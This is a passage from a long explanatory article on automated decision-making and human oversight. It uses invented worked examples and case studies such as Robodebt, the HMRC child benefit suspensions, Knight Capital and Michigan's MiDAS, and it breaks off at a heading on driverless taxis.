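# Removing humans from decisions: efficiency against safety, fairness and explainability

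## What removing the human means, and the four values at stake

An automated decision is one that software makes and that takes effect without a person judging the case. Public agencies settle benefit claims this way, lenders decide loan applications, employers screen out job applicants and online platforms lock accounts. Organisations automate such decisions mostly to save money and time, and also so that people in the same circumstances get the same answer. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how European Union institutions handle personal data, points out that fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic can automate a decision without artificial intelligence.

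"Removing the human" is an imprecise phrase, because a decision passes through several stages and people may do different work at each. Whether decisions become safer, fairer or easier to explain depends on which stage the organisation automates and what the person there contributed.

### From data to appeal

A claim for a disability benefit, for example, begins as data. The claimant or a visiting assessor fills in a form, and software fetches income records. From these data the software may compute a score, often an estimate of the probability that the claimant qualifies. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) writes the score for case *i* as *p*ᵢ = Pr(*y*ᵢ = 1 | *x*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the data and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A calibrated score matches real frequencies, so about 95% of cases with a score of 0.95 should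 turn out to be yes cases.

A score settles nothing until somebody sets a threshold. With a lower threshold τₗ and an upper threshold τᵤ, the rule runs:

- if *p*ᵢ < τₗ, the answer is an automatic no;
- if τₗ ≤ *p*ᵢ < τᵤ, a person reviews the case;
- if *p*ᵢ ≥ τᵤ, the answer is an automatic yes.

These two numbers determine how many cases a person sees. If they are equal, there is no middle band, and the result is full automation, in which no person judges any case before the decision takes effect. If τₗ is 0 and τᵤ is above 1, every case goes to a person. Anything between is selective automation, in which software decides some cases and sends the rest to a person. The framework assumes perfect calibration, which real classifiers don't achieve. A case with a confident but wrong score never reaches the middle band, where a person would review it.

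Choosing the thresholds is therefore a policy decision, even if it looks like a technical setting. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) explains that an organisation can automate more or fewer cases by moving a threshold, without retraining the model. Anyone who later examines a decision needs to know both the score and the threshold that applied at the time.

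The next stage is the action, such as starting a payment or sending a refusal. Michigan's unemployment agency automated everything up to and including this stage with a system called MiDAS. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how, with no person involved, the system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages.

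A person can review a decision before it takes effect, in time to prevent harm, or check a sample of past decisions afterwards. Review means little unless the reviewer can override the system by replacing its decision in a particular case. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also calls for authority to halt the whole system, logs of decisions and overrides, and realistic time limits. Under the checklist, an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly, but this does not rule out planned referral of some cases to a person. In one EDPS example, a welfare system passes a claim to an operator when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared.

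An appeal differs from a review because the person affected starts it. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare two applicants whose credit files contain a mistake. One can tell a loan officer about it, while the other applies through an automated process and may have nobody to tell. An organisation can remove people from review and keep them for appeals, so the two choices should be examined separately.

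### Degrees of human involvement

The usual labels describe the person's role in each decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can step in, but does not have to approve each decision. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without approval or supervision. Usage varies, though, and Crootof and colleagues treat anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in the loop", even someone who only rubber-stamps it.

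These labels do not specify how much the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort designs by the queries the machine sends to the person, and they count a query as real only if the answer can change which results remain possible. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries, and the person can only stop the process. An "endpoint action" has one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. "Involved interaction" has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, so machine and person pass the work back and forth. A route planner for drivers can take any of these forms by presenting one route to accept or reject, presenting several to choose from, or involving the driver from the choice of destination onwards. Designs that are formally equivalent can still differ greatly in practice. For example, twenty yes-or-no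 questions can single out the same route as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million), but no driver could use a list that long.

A person's presence also does not guarantee that a person decides. If an operator accepts an output because a machine produced it (automation bias), the EDPS regards the process as automated in effect, which the researcher Ben Wagner called "quasi-automation". Even fully automated systems involve people, as Crootof and colleagues observe, because people choose the design, select the data and frame the question that the system answers. An organisation that claims to have removed the human therefore has to specify the task. In Crootof and colleagues' example, a lift is fully automated if its task is to travel to a floor on request, but not if the task includes choosing the floor.

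### What the person was doing

A person's most obvious contribution to a decision is to read the evidence and judge whether it meets the standard. This is the part that software most visibly takes over, and the person's other work is easy to overlook. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human working alongside an algorithm may fill, often several at once.

Human reviewers can catch errors. A later audit of MiDAS found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person took part, compared with 44% when a person reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' effect, and a process that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is a poor safeguard. Reviewers may also correct bias when an output fits the data but reproduces a pattern that society rejects.

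Making exceptions is a different skill, because an exception may be needed even when the software has applied its rule perfectly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system for allocating home carers that had a field for foot problems. An assessor visited one claimant and recorded none, because the claimant was an amputee. The assessor saw the relevant fact, but the form had no place for it and the assessor's role no longer included discretion. However, Crootof and colleagues warn that if tailoring decisions to individual cases becomes the default, the organisation loses the consistency of treating like cases alike and the savings of a general rule.

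People also give reasons, which help those affected to accept a decision or contest it. The reasons may be rationalisations, particularly if the official never understood how the software reached its output. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman provides some evidence that human involvement matters to the public. It found that the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as the involvement of AI rose, but that it mattered far more whether somebody had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated them.

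Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. It is reasonable to hold a person responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Someone who had none of these becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human, who takes the blame and shields the system and its makers. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen instances in which Tesla's driver-assistance software gave up control less than a second before impact.

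The remaining roles have less to do with getting ordinary cases right. A person may take over when the system breaks down, show respect to the individual whose case is being decided, slow a process that would otherwise run too fast, help users deal with the software, preserve a job, or just show that somebody has done something about the risks. An organisation loses much more by removing the only official who could hear an objection than by removing a rubber-stamper, who provides little beyond the appearance of oversight.

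### Three kinds of automation

What is lost when a human is removed also depends on where the decision rule comes from. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation. They start by observing that most high-stakes decisions were made by bureaucracies rather than by individuals acting alone, under written rules and with procedures for challenge and correction. The argument that human brains are black boxes too is therefore no defence of software.

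In the first kind, programmers translate an agency's existing rules, such as its policy on eligibility, into software. This makes decisions more consistent, but programmers may misread the policy. Where it is vague, they may decide what it means themselves and so make policy without the authority to do so. Bugs also do damage, as when British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years on the basis of faulty software.

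The second kind imitates human judgement. Machine learning, which finds patterns in examples, replaces an informal practice that nobody wrote down, such as grading essays. The model learns to predict the mark a teacher would have given. It can smooth out differences between teachers, but it can also copy their prejudices while looking objective. It may also arrive at similar marks in a different way, for instance by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to accompany good essays but is weak evidence of a coherent argument.

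The third kind learns a new rule from data. Decision-makers choose a target, such as an applicant's future grades at college, and the computer finds the weighting of criteria that best predicts it. This is called "predictive optimization". The computer takes over making the rule, which committees used to do by arguing about which criteria should count, though a person might still apply the finished rule by hand. The advantage is that a criterion counts only if it helps predict the target. The danger now lies in the choice of target. One healthcare system predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs and so underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care, because equally sick Black patients had cost less to treat.

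### The four values

Efficiency is how many decisions of a given quality an organisation makes for the money and time it spends. The definition includes quality because a cheap process that makes more mistakes may only shift the burden to the people affected by the decisions.

Safety means that harm is unlikely and, when it occurs, small. Expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, is a useful but incomplete summary. Suppose one design wrongs one person a day, and another wrongs nobody for ten years and then 3,650 people on a single day. If each person suffers the same harm, the expected harm is about equal, but the second design could overwhelm every office that might remedy the harm. Safety therefore includes protection against rare, severe harm.

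Fairness has no single agreed definition. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) equate it with the absence of undesirable bias, and treat discrimination as the form of unfairness tied to particular data such as ethnic origin or gender. They note that many of the technical definitions are incompatible. They also insist on comparing the risk of discrimination with the risk without the system, since human decision-makers have biases too. Much of the dispute over fairness arises because people want like cases to be treated alike, but also want decisions to take account of what is unusual about the individual.

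Explainability means that explanations are available, either of the system as a whole or of a single result. Castelluccia and Le Métayer distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of the code, its documentation and parameters, and any training data. A claimant could receive all of that and still not know why their claim was refused. They also distinguish explainability from accountability, the obligation to justify one's actions and face sanctions if the justification is inadequate.

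### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

A trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one value means accepting less of another. Suppose that design P costs $10 a case and gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, Q costs $6 and gets 8 wrong, and R costs $11 and also gets 8 wrong. Choosing between P and Q involves a trade-off, but rejecting R does not, since P is both cheaper and more accurate. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs for which no available alternative is better on one value without being worse on another. If these are the only three options, P and Q form the frontier.

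Many changes can move a system from R's position towards the frontier. For example, correcting a line of code that misstates the policy can reduce harm, make the treatment of claimants more equal, make the stated reasons true and save the cost of appeals. Adding a person can move a system away from the frontier. Crootof and colleagues warn that a badly designed combination of human and machine may combine human slowness and bias with the inflexibility of software.

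Other conflicts are harder to resolve through design. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that organisations could often add procedural protections to automated systems but are reluctant to, because the protections reduce the savings that motivated the automation. Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a process puts more real queries to a person, it becomes easier to explain, but responsibility for the result becomes harder to attribute. They call this trade-off unavoidable, though a good record of who answered which query would presumably ease it.

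### The benefits agency

An example with invented figures helps quantify such choices. A benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Each claim a caseworker decides costs $20, and each wrong decision costs $500. The agency's software has high confidence in its decisions on 80,000 claims and low confidence on the other 20,000. Group A files 90,000 of the claims and group B files 10,000.

| | Software is sure | Software is unsure |
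|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| From group A | 76,000 | 14,000 |
| From group B | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong if software decides | 2% | 17% |
| Wrong if a caseworker decides | 7.5% | 10% |

For simplicity, the error rates in each column hold for both groups, and the example leaves out the cost of building and running the software.

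## Efficiency: what is saved when no person decides

If caseworkers decide all 100,000 claims a year at $20 each, their labour costs the benefits agency $2.0m. They make 6,000 wrong decisions among the 80,000 claims that the software classifies with high confidence and 2,000 among the other 20,000. At $500 each, those 8,000 errors cost $4.0m, which brings the total to $6.0m a year.

Full automation saves the agency $3.5m, of which $2.0m is labour and $1.5m comes from fewer errors. The software makes 5,000 errors, which cost $2.5m. Of these, 1,600 are on claims where its confidence is high and 3,400 are on the rest. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from the high-confidence claims. On the others, the software makes 1,400 more errors than caseworkers would, which is the case for sending only those claims to people.

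These totals leave out the cost of the software, so $3.5m is also the most the agency could spend on it each year without losing money. They also leave out faster decisions and more consistent treatment, which are harder to price.

### Labour, waiting and consistency

Labour is the easiest saving to measure, but software accurate enough to replace a person can be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be. Good performance may be fairly cheap, while near-perfect performance can cost orders of magnitude more. Past some point, further accuracy costs more than the labour it saves, and the firm does better to keep people for the remaining work. The researchers applied the model to computer vision, software that interprets images, using a survey of 3,778 experts. They estimate that a firm acting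 alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the work that computer vision could affect, measured by pay. The share rises sharply when many firms use the same system and split its development cost.

These results apply only partly to a benefits agency. An agency that translates written rules into ordinary code doesn't need more training data to improve accuracy, and a large agency can spread a fixed cost over many claims.

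Waiting time depends on spare capacity. Suppose the agency receives 2,000 claims a week and its caseworkers can decide 2,200. If a recession raises claims to 3,000 a week for ten weeks, the backlog grows by 800 a week and reaches 8,000. Once claims return to normal, the caseworkers can decide only 200 extra claims a week, so they need another 40 weeks to clear the backlog. The agency could hire enough staff for the peak, but it would pay them to be idle for most of the year. Software can decide the extra claims as they arrive, if the data are complete. A person who is wrongly refused loses this benefit, because they must wait for a correction instead.

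Human decisions are also inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that, in criminal justice, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. Behavioural scientists call this unwanted variation "noise". Fixed software removes it, since the same inputs always produce the same output. That makes an organisation's decisions easier to predict and mistakes in the rule easier to find. However, consistent decisions aren't necessarily accurate, since software that refuses every claim is consistent but also refuses valid ones.

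### Statistical against expert prediction

The accuracy gain in the agency example is invented, but research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book suggests that such gains are realistic. Meehl asked whether experts or formulas predict better from information such as test results, life history and interview ratings. In the "clinical" method, an expert judges the information, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. The "mechanical" method uses an equation or another fixed procedure. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method is almost always at least as accurate.

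Formulas have a modest advantage in accuracy over expert judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies of human health and behaviour, found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two performed about equally well. Even then, the formula is more efficient because it costs much less to apply to each case.

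These studies compare ways of combining information and don't settle who should collect it. In the home-care case, the assessor could see that the claimant had no foot, but the form had no field for that. An organisation could therefore gain accuracy by letting a formula weigh the facts, then lose it again by dismissing the people who gathered them.

In a well-known experiment, Dressel and Farid found that people with no legal training predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but in three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate. The gap was particularly large when participants were not told straight after each prediction whether they had been right. The algorithms were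 also more accurate when they and the participants had a richer set of risk factors. Real decision-makers seldom get immediate feedback, and a court may wait years to learn whether somebody has reoffended, so the conditions in which people matched the algorithms are unlike those in which judges work.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions are a demanding test of whether software would do better than professionals. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past New York City cases and compared its choices with the judges'.

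The records show only how released defendants behaved, so if the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files could make the algorithm look better than it is. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom, missing from the file, that showed the jailed defendant was more dangerous than the others.

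Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar groups of defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm jail the 10 it ranks as riskiest. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are known, so nobody has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. If fewer of them offend than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge at the same jailing rate.

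In the researchers' policy simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in these figures mostly means failure to appear in court, the risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law. The simulation also releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the figures depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done if released, though the comparison between lenient and strict judges supports those estimates.

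Judges may also care about outcomes that the algorithm does not predict, such as violent crime. They could then look mistaken only because the researchers scored them on the wrong outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. That makes it hard to explain the judges' results as a deliberate trade-off between aims. But this was a simulation on past cases, and defendants, lawyers and police might change their behaviour if a court adopted the algorithm.

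### Robodebt

An organisation can also cut its own costs by handing work to the people its decisions affect. Australia did this on a large scale from 2016 to 2019 with an automated welfare debt programme known as Robodebt.

The programme looked for people who had received too much benefit because they had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. This method, called income averaging, gives the wrong answer for anyone whose earnings vary. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and truthfully declare no income for the 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to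 have hidden A$13,000.

Officials had long known that such mismatches occur. Previously, staff investigated a mismatch before raising a debt, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed this check and required recipients to prove that they did not owe the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they failed to reply or no longer had the payslips, the agency could treat the average as their actual earnings. Somebody still had to find out what the person had earned each fortnight, but that work had passed from officials with legal powers to obtain records to people on benefits without such powers.

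The Robodebt programme pursued hundreds of thousands of people for false debts before a court ruled it illegal, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World (2025). A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement*, 2025). The commission's 2023 report linked the programme to at least three deaths by suicide and found that some senior officials had known it was probably unlawful (The Daily Aus, *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*).

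The government has been paying for the programme ever since. The first settlement, in 2020, was worth more than A$1.8bn, according to InDaily. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the settlement payments made in 2022 at only about A$112m, so most of the A$1.8bn must have been refunds and cancelled debts. After the royal commission's findings, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475m, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Reuters put the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4bn.

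On top of the A$475m in compensation, the government will pay A$13.5m in legal costs and up to A$60m for administration, together as much as 15% of the compensation. Gordon Legal, the law firm the court appointed to run the scheme, expects payments to people who choose an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, about twelve years after Robodebt began. An official who judged Robodebt by its first few annual budgets would have seen the savings but almost none of these costs.

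### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit. In 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. HMRC says that its staff made each suspension by hand, so the decisions were not automated, but the case is relevant because HMRC saved labour by removing one skilled check. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes what followed in unusual detail in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

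HMRC first tried the idea in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff checked payroll tax records before opening an enquiry and dropped the case if the claimant still appeared to be working in Britain, which removed about one match in eight. HMRC had planned to use similar staff for the full rollout, but they were not available in time. It brought in temporary workers instead, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) described the purpose of the move as streamlining. HMRC made the decision to move the check at a working level, without formally assessing the risks.

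The travel data were not reliable enough for this use. They recorded intended departures as well as actual ones. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. Northern Ireland residents who flew home through Dublin were especially at risk of being wrongly flagged. Of the 826 people in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry, 744 turned out to be eligible.

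HMRC took months to establish how many suspensions were wrong. In January 2026 it told Parliament that payments had resumed for 17,048 claimants, or 71% (Civil Service World, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). It later found that it had mistakenly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its correction in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In September its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that by late July HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found 14,400 claimants eligible (61%) and 9,300 ineligible (39%).

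Even with correct records, early results would have misled anyone judging the exercise. On the corrected figures, 8% of the cases closed by the end of December involved an ineligible claimant, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February. Eligible people could often show quickly that they were eligible, while confirming that a claimant was ineligible took longer.

The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in October, it cleared 5,327 people, about 38% of those whom the National Audit Office counted as wrongly suspended. Most of the others would probably have lost their payments anyway, because payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or out of work. Even in the pilot, with experienced staff doing the full check, 1,411 of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. A larger fault was that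 HMRC stopped payments before questioning claimants. Since March 2026 it has given them a month to reply before suspending payments.

HMRC also made it harder for claimants to reply. People who had travelled to most European countries received a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. HMRC opened about 270 enquiries in one week of early September and 5,240 in a week of late October. By then it was handling around 3,000 calls a week from claimants. HMRC could now suspend payments much faster than claimants could prove their eligibility or staff could answer them.

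HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60m, before costs, against the £128m it had assumed for the year. The savings fell short mainly because HMRC found about 9,500 ineligible claims instead of the expected 20,475. The saving per ineligible claim, about £6,300, was almost exactly as planned. The exercise still recovered a good deal of public money, but a less hurried rollout might have recovered more, since HMRC had to stop opening cases while it repaired the process. In September Marks expected the savings over five years to fall below the £350m forecast in 2024.

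HMRC has not yet produced a revised figure for what the intervention and the repairs cost. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 22 pence for each claimant wrongly suspended. HMRC pays compensation only to those who can show financial loss or distress, yet it cited this low total as a sign of how claimants had fared. It could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average for their money.

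### Whose costs count

An organisation should therefore count claimants' time, appeals, corrections and compensation before it calls a change efficient, but it should count each loss only once. If a claimant loses $500 and the agency later pays $500 in compensation, the loss moves from the claimant to the agency. Society has still lost $500, plus the cost of arranging the payment.

The benefits agency shows how much this can matter. Suppose that of the $500 cost of each error, the agency bears $100 in staff time and corrections, and the claimant bears $400 in lost income and effort. The agency then buys poor software that gets 20% of claims wrong:

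| | Caseworkers decide | Poor software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Labour | $2.0m | $0 |
| Errors, agency's share | $0.8m | $2.0m |
| **Cost in the agency's accounts** | **$2.8m** | **$2.0m** |
| Errors, claimants' share | $3.2m | $8.0m |
| **Full cost** | **$6.0m** | **$10.0m** |

The agency's accounts show a saving of $0.8m, but the agency and claimants together are $4.0m worse off. When costs to both are counted, software with no running costs is better than the caseworkers only if it gets fewer than 12% of claims wrong.

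The same rule applies to the process the software would replace. Caseworkers' mistakes and the weeks people spend in a queue also cost claimants money. A critic who counts the 5,000 errors made by the agency's original software but ignores the caseworkers' 8,000 also leaves out costs.

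## Safety: how errors turn into harm when nobody checks them

A wrong decision does harm only once it takes effect. If a caseworker notices that software has misread a payslip and corrects the award before it goes out, the claimant loses nothing. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, build this idea into a formula for the expected loss from one decision:

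E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for instance by producing a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. The formula assumes that a failure causes harm whenever it takes effect, and only then, so P(H | F, A) is the share of failures that nobody stops.

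In an invented example from the paper, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, its system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of the failures take effect, the expected loss is $1.275m a month. If reviewers let only 15% through, the expected loss falls to $225,000. After paying $100,000 a month for the review, the lender is $950,000 a month better off.

The paper sets A to the highest of three scores, which measure how much authority the software has, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. Making the software quick to override therefore doesn't lower A if nobody notices a failure for a week.

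Oversight costs money, so Srivastava and Sah also write down the total cost of each decision:

TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The first two terms are the direct cost of the automated process and the cost of human oversight. Both fall as automation rises, while the expected loss grows. At the best level, A\*, the slopes cancel out:

C′_auto(A\*) + C′_oversight(A\*) + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A\*)/dA = 0

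An organisation should keep automating until the next step would add as much expected harm as it saves in running costs. This rule gives the lowest total of running costs and expected harm if both curves are convex, meaning that each step saves less and adds more harm than the one before. If every step saves more than the harm it adds, full automation gives the lowest total.

Srivastava and Sah conclude that highly automated organisations should move money from improving their models to controlling what the models can do, but the formula doesn't imply this. When most failures take effect, preventing one is worth more because it would probably have done harm. Whether to buy better models or better controls depends on what each costs.

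### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people only remove errors, but they also add them. On the claims where the benefits agency's software is sure, caseworkers would make 6,000 errors to the software's 1,600. No value of P(H | F, A) can represent that increase, since a probability can't exceed 1. A fuller expression for the error rate after review is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)a

where p is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and a is the share of its correct decisions that they turn into wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if pc is greater than (1 − p)a. Suppose that reviewers correct half of the software's errors, which not all real reviewers would manage. On the claims where the software is sure, they do more harm than good if they spoil more than about 1% of its correct decisions. On the claims where it is unsure, they can spoil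 up to about 10%.

The formula also counts no loss when software does exactly what its designers specified. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis et al., 2022), a guide for company boards and managers, treats software that works as specified as a common source of harm. A supermarket that sets its software to maximise grocery sales may promote only unhealthy food, because nobody thought to rule that out. Robodebt's software likewise averaged incomes as its designers intended. Staff applying a bad rule by hand can sometimes see that the result is absurd and ignore the rule.

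One could repair the formula by counting any unlawful or plainly unintended output as a failure. P(F) would then be much harder to measure, since testing software against its specification can't detect a fault in the specification.

### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost a fortune in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how the loss happened.

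In late July Knight updated the software that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

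When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Because the function had no working counter, it kept sending orders for shares Knight had already traded. Knight made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and was left with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. The SEC put the loss at over $460m, more than the widely quoted $440m that Srivastava and Sah use.

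People were on the loop throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen sounded no alarm, did not show the limits that applied, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account holding the position had a $2m limit, but no control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. While searching for the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

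People could not have approved each order at this speed. The SEC largely criticised the lack of automatic controls, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or one that stopped trading at a set limit. An organisation can therefore take people out of a fast process and still have automatic checks on it.

Srivastava and Sah's calculation is much weaker than the case itself. They set the $440m loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500m, where P(F) is the chance of failure and $500m is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost, and infer that P(F) was about 0.98 for each software release. But Knight lost $440m on one day, while the formula gives an average over all the days on which something might have gone wrong. If the chance of failure had been 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been $450,000 per release, and Knight could still have lost $440m on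 the day it failed, so P(F) can't be inferred from that one loss. Srivastava and Sah also estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, but this depends on a propagation probability that they assumed.

### When errors come together

Knight's unwanted trades had a common cause. Errors like these, which occur together because many cases pass through the same faulty rule or model, are called correlated errors. They can make a system much more dangerous without changing its average error rate.

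Suppose that software decides n cases, each with probability p of being wrong, and that the errors in any two cases have correlation ρ. The average number of errors is np, whatever the correlation, but the variance is

Var = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the bracket equals 1. Because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, even a tiny correlation matters when one system decides a great many cases.

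Under full automation, the benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year with an error rate of 5%, so it makes 5,000 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 69, and almost every year has between 4,800 and 5,200 errors. If the correlation ρ between errors is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 2,180. This correlation could arise if the agency made 4,500 errors in nineteen years out of twenty and 14,500 in the other, perhaps because a faulty update went unnoticed.

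If the agency has enough staff to correct 6,000 errors a year, it keeps up in ordinary years. In the bad year, 8,500 people are left waiting, and each may lose much more than the usual $500 as rent and bills fall due. The severity of an error then depends on how many others happen at the same time, and a fixed average for E[S | H] does not account for this.

Human errors are correlated too, because caseworkers share forms, training and guidance. But their lapses of attention are closer to independent, and a caseworker who misunderstands a rule affects only their own cases. Software with the same mistake applies it to every claim, although one correction can also fix every later claim if somebody notices the fault.

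### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had cases of both kinds, some decided by MiDAS alone and some that staff also handled. The state introduced the system in 2013 to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). After public criticism, the agency reviewed all the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the findings that claimants had not appealed:

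| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Reversed on review | 85% | 44% |

The software's often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage, when the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

Part of the gap may come from differences between the cases, because the agency did not assign them at random. According to Government Technology, the software working alone also processed old cases, some dating back to 2007. A 2014 report on the agency had warned that old cases were more complicated, partly because staff had to work with data converted from another system. The table also excludes 4,955 findings that claimants had taken through appeals, which may have differed from the rest.

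A reversal also does not always mean that the whole original decision was wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The software had often been right about the overpayment, although the fraud finding was wrong and carried a penalty. Other decisions were reversed because of new evidence. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 investigator cases it had reviewed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 15% of those reversals to new information from the claimant and another 7.5% to information that arrived after the original decision.

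Income averaging of the kind Robodebt used, here applied to quarterly wages, was by far the largest cause, at 72%. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff had handled about 4,900 of these findings. An investigator who applies the same faulty rule as the software is little protection against it, so the errors remain correlated even with a person in the process.

An agency that has to withdraw 85% of its automatic fraud findings should not have been making them automatically, regardless of how accurate its investigators would have been. The agency stopped doing so in August 2015. Those affected waited almost nine years for a $20m settlement.

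### Driverless taxis

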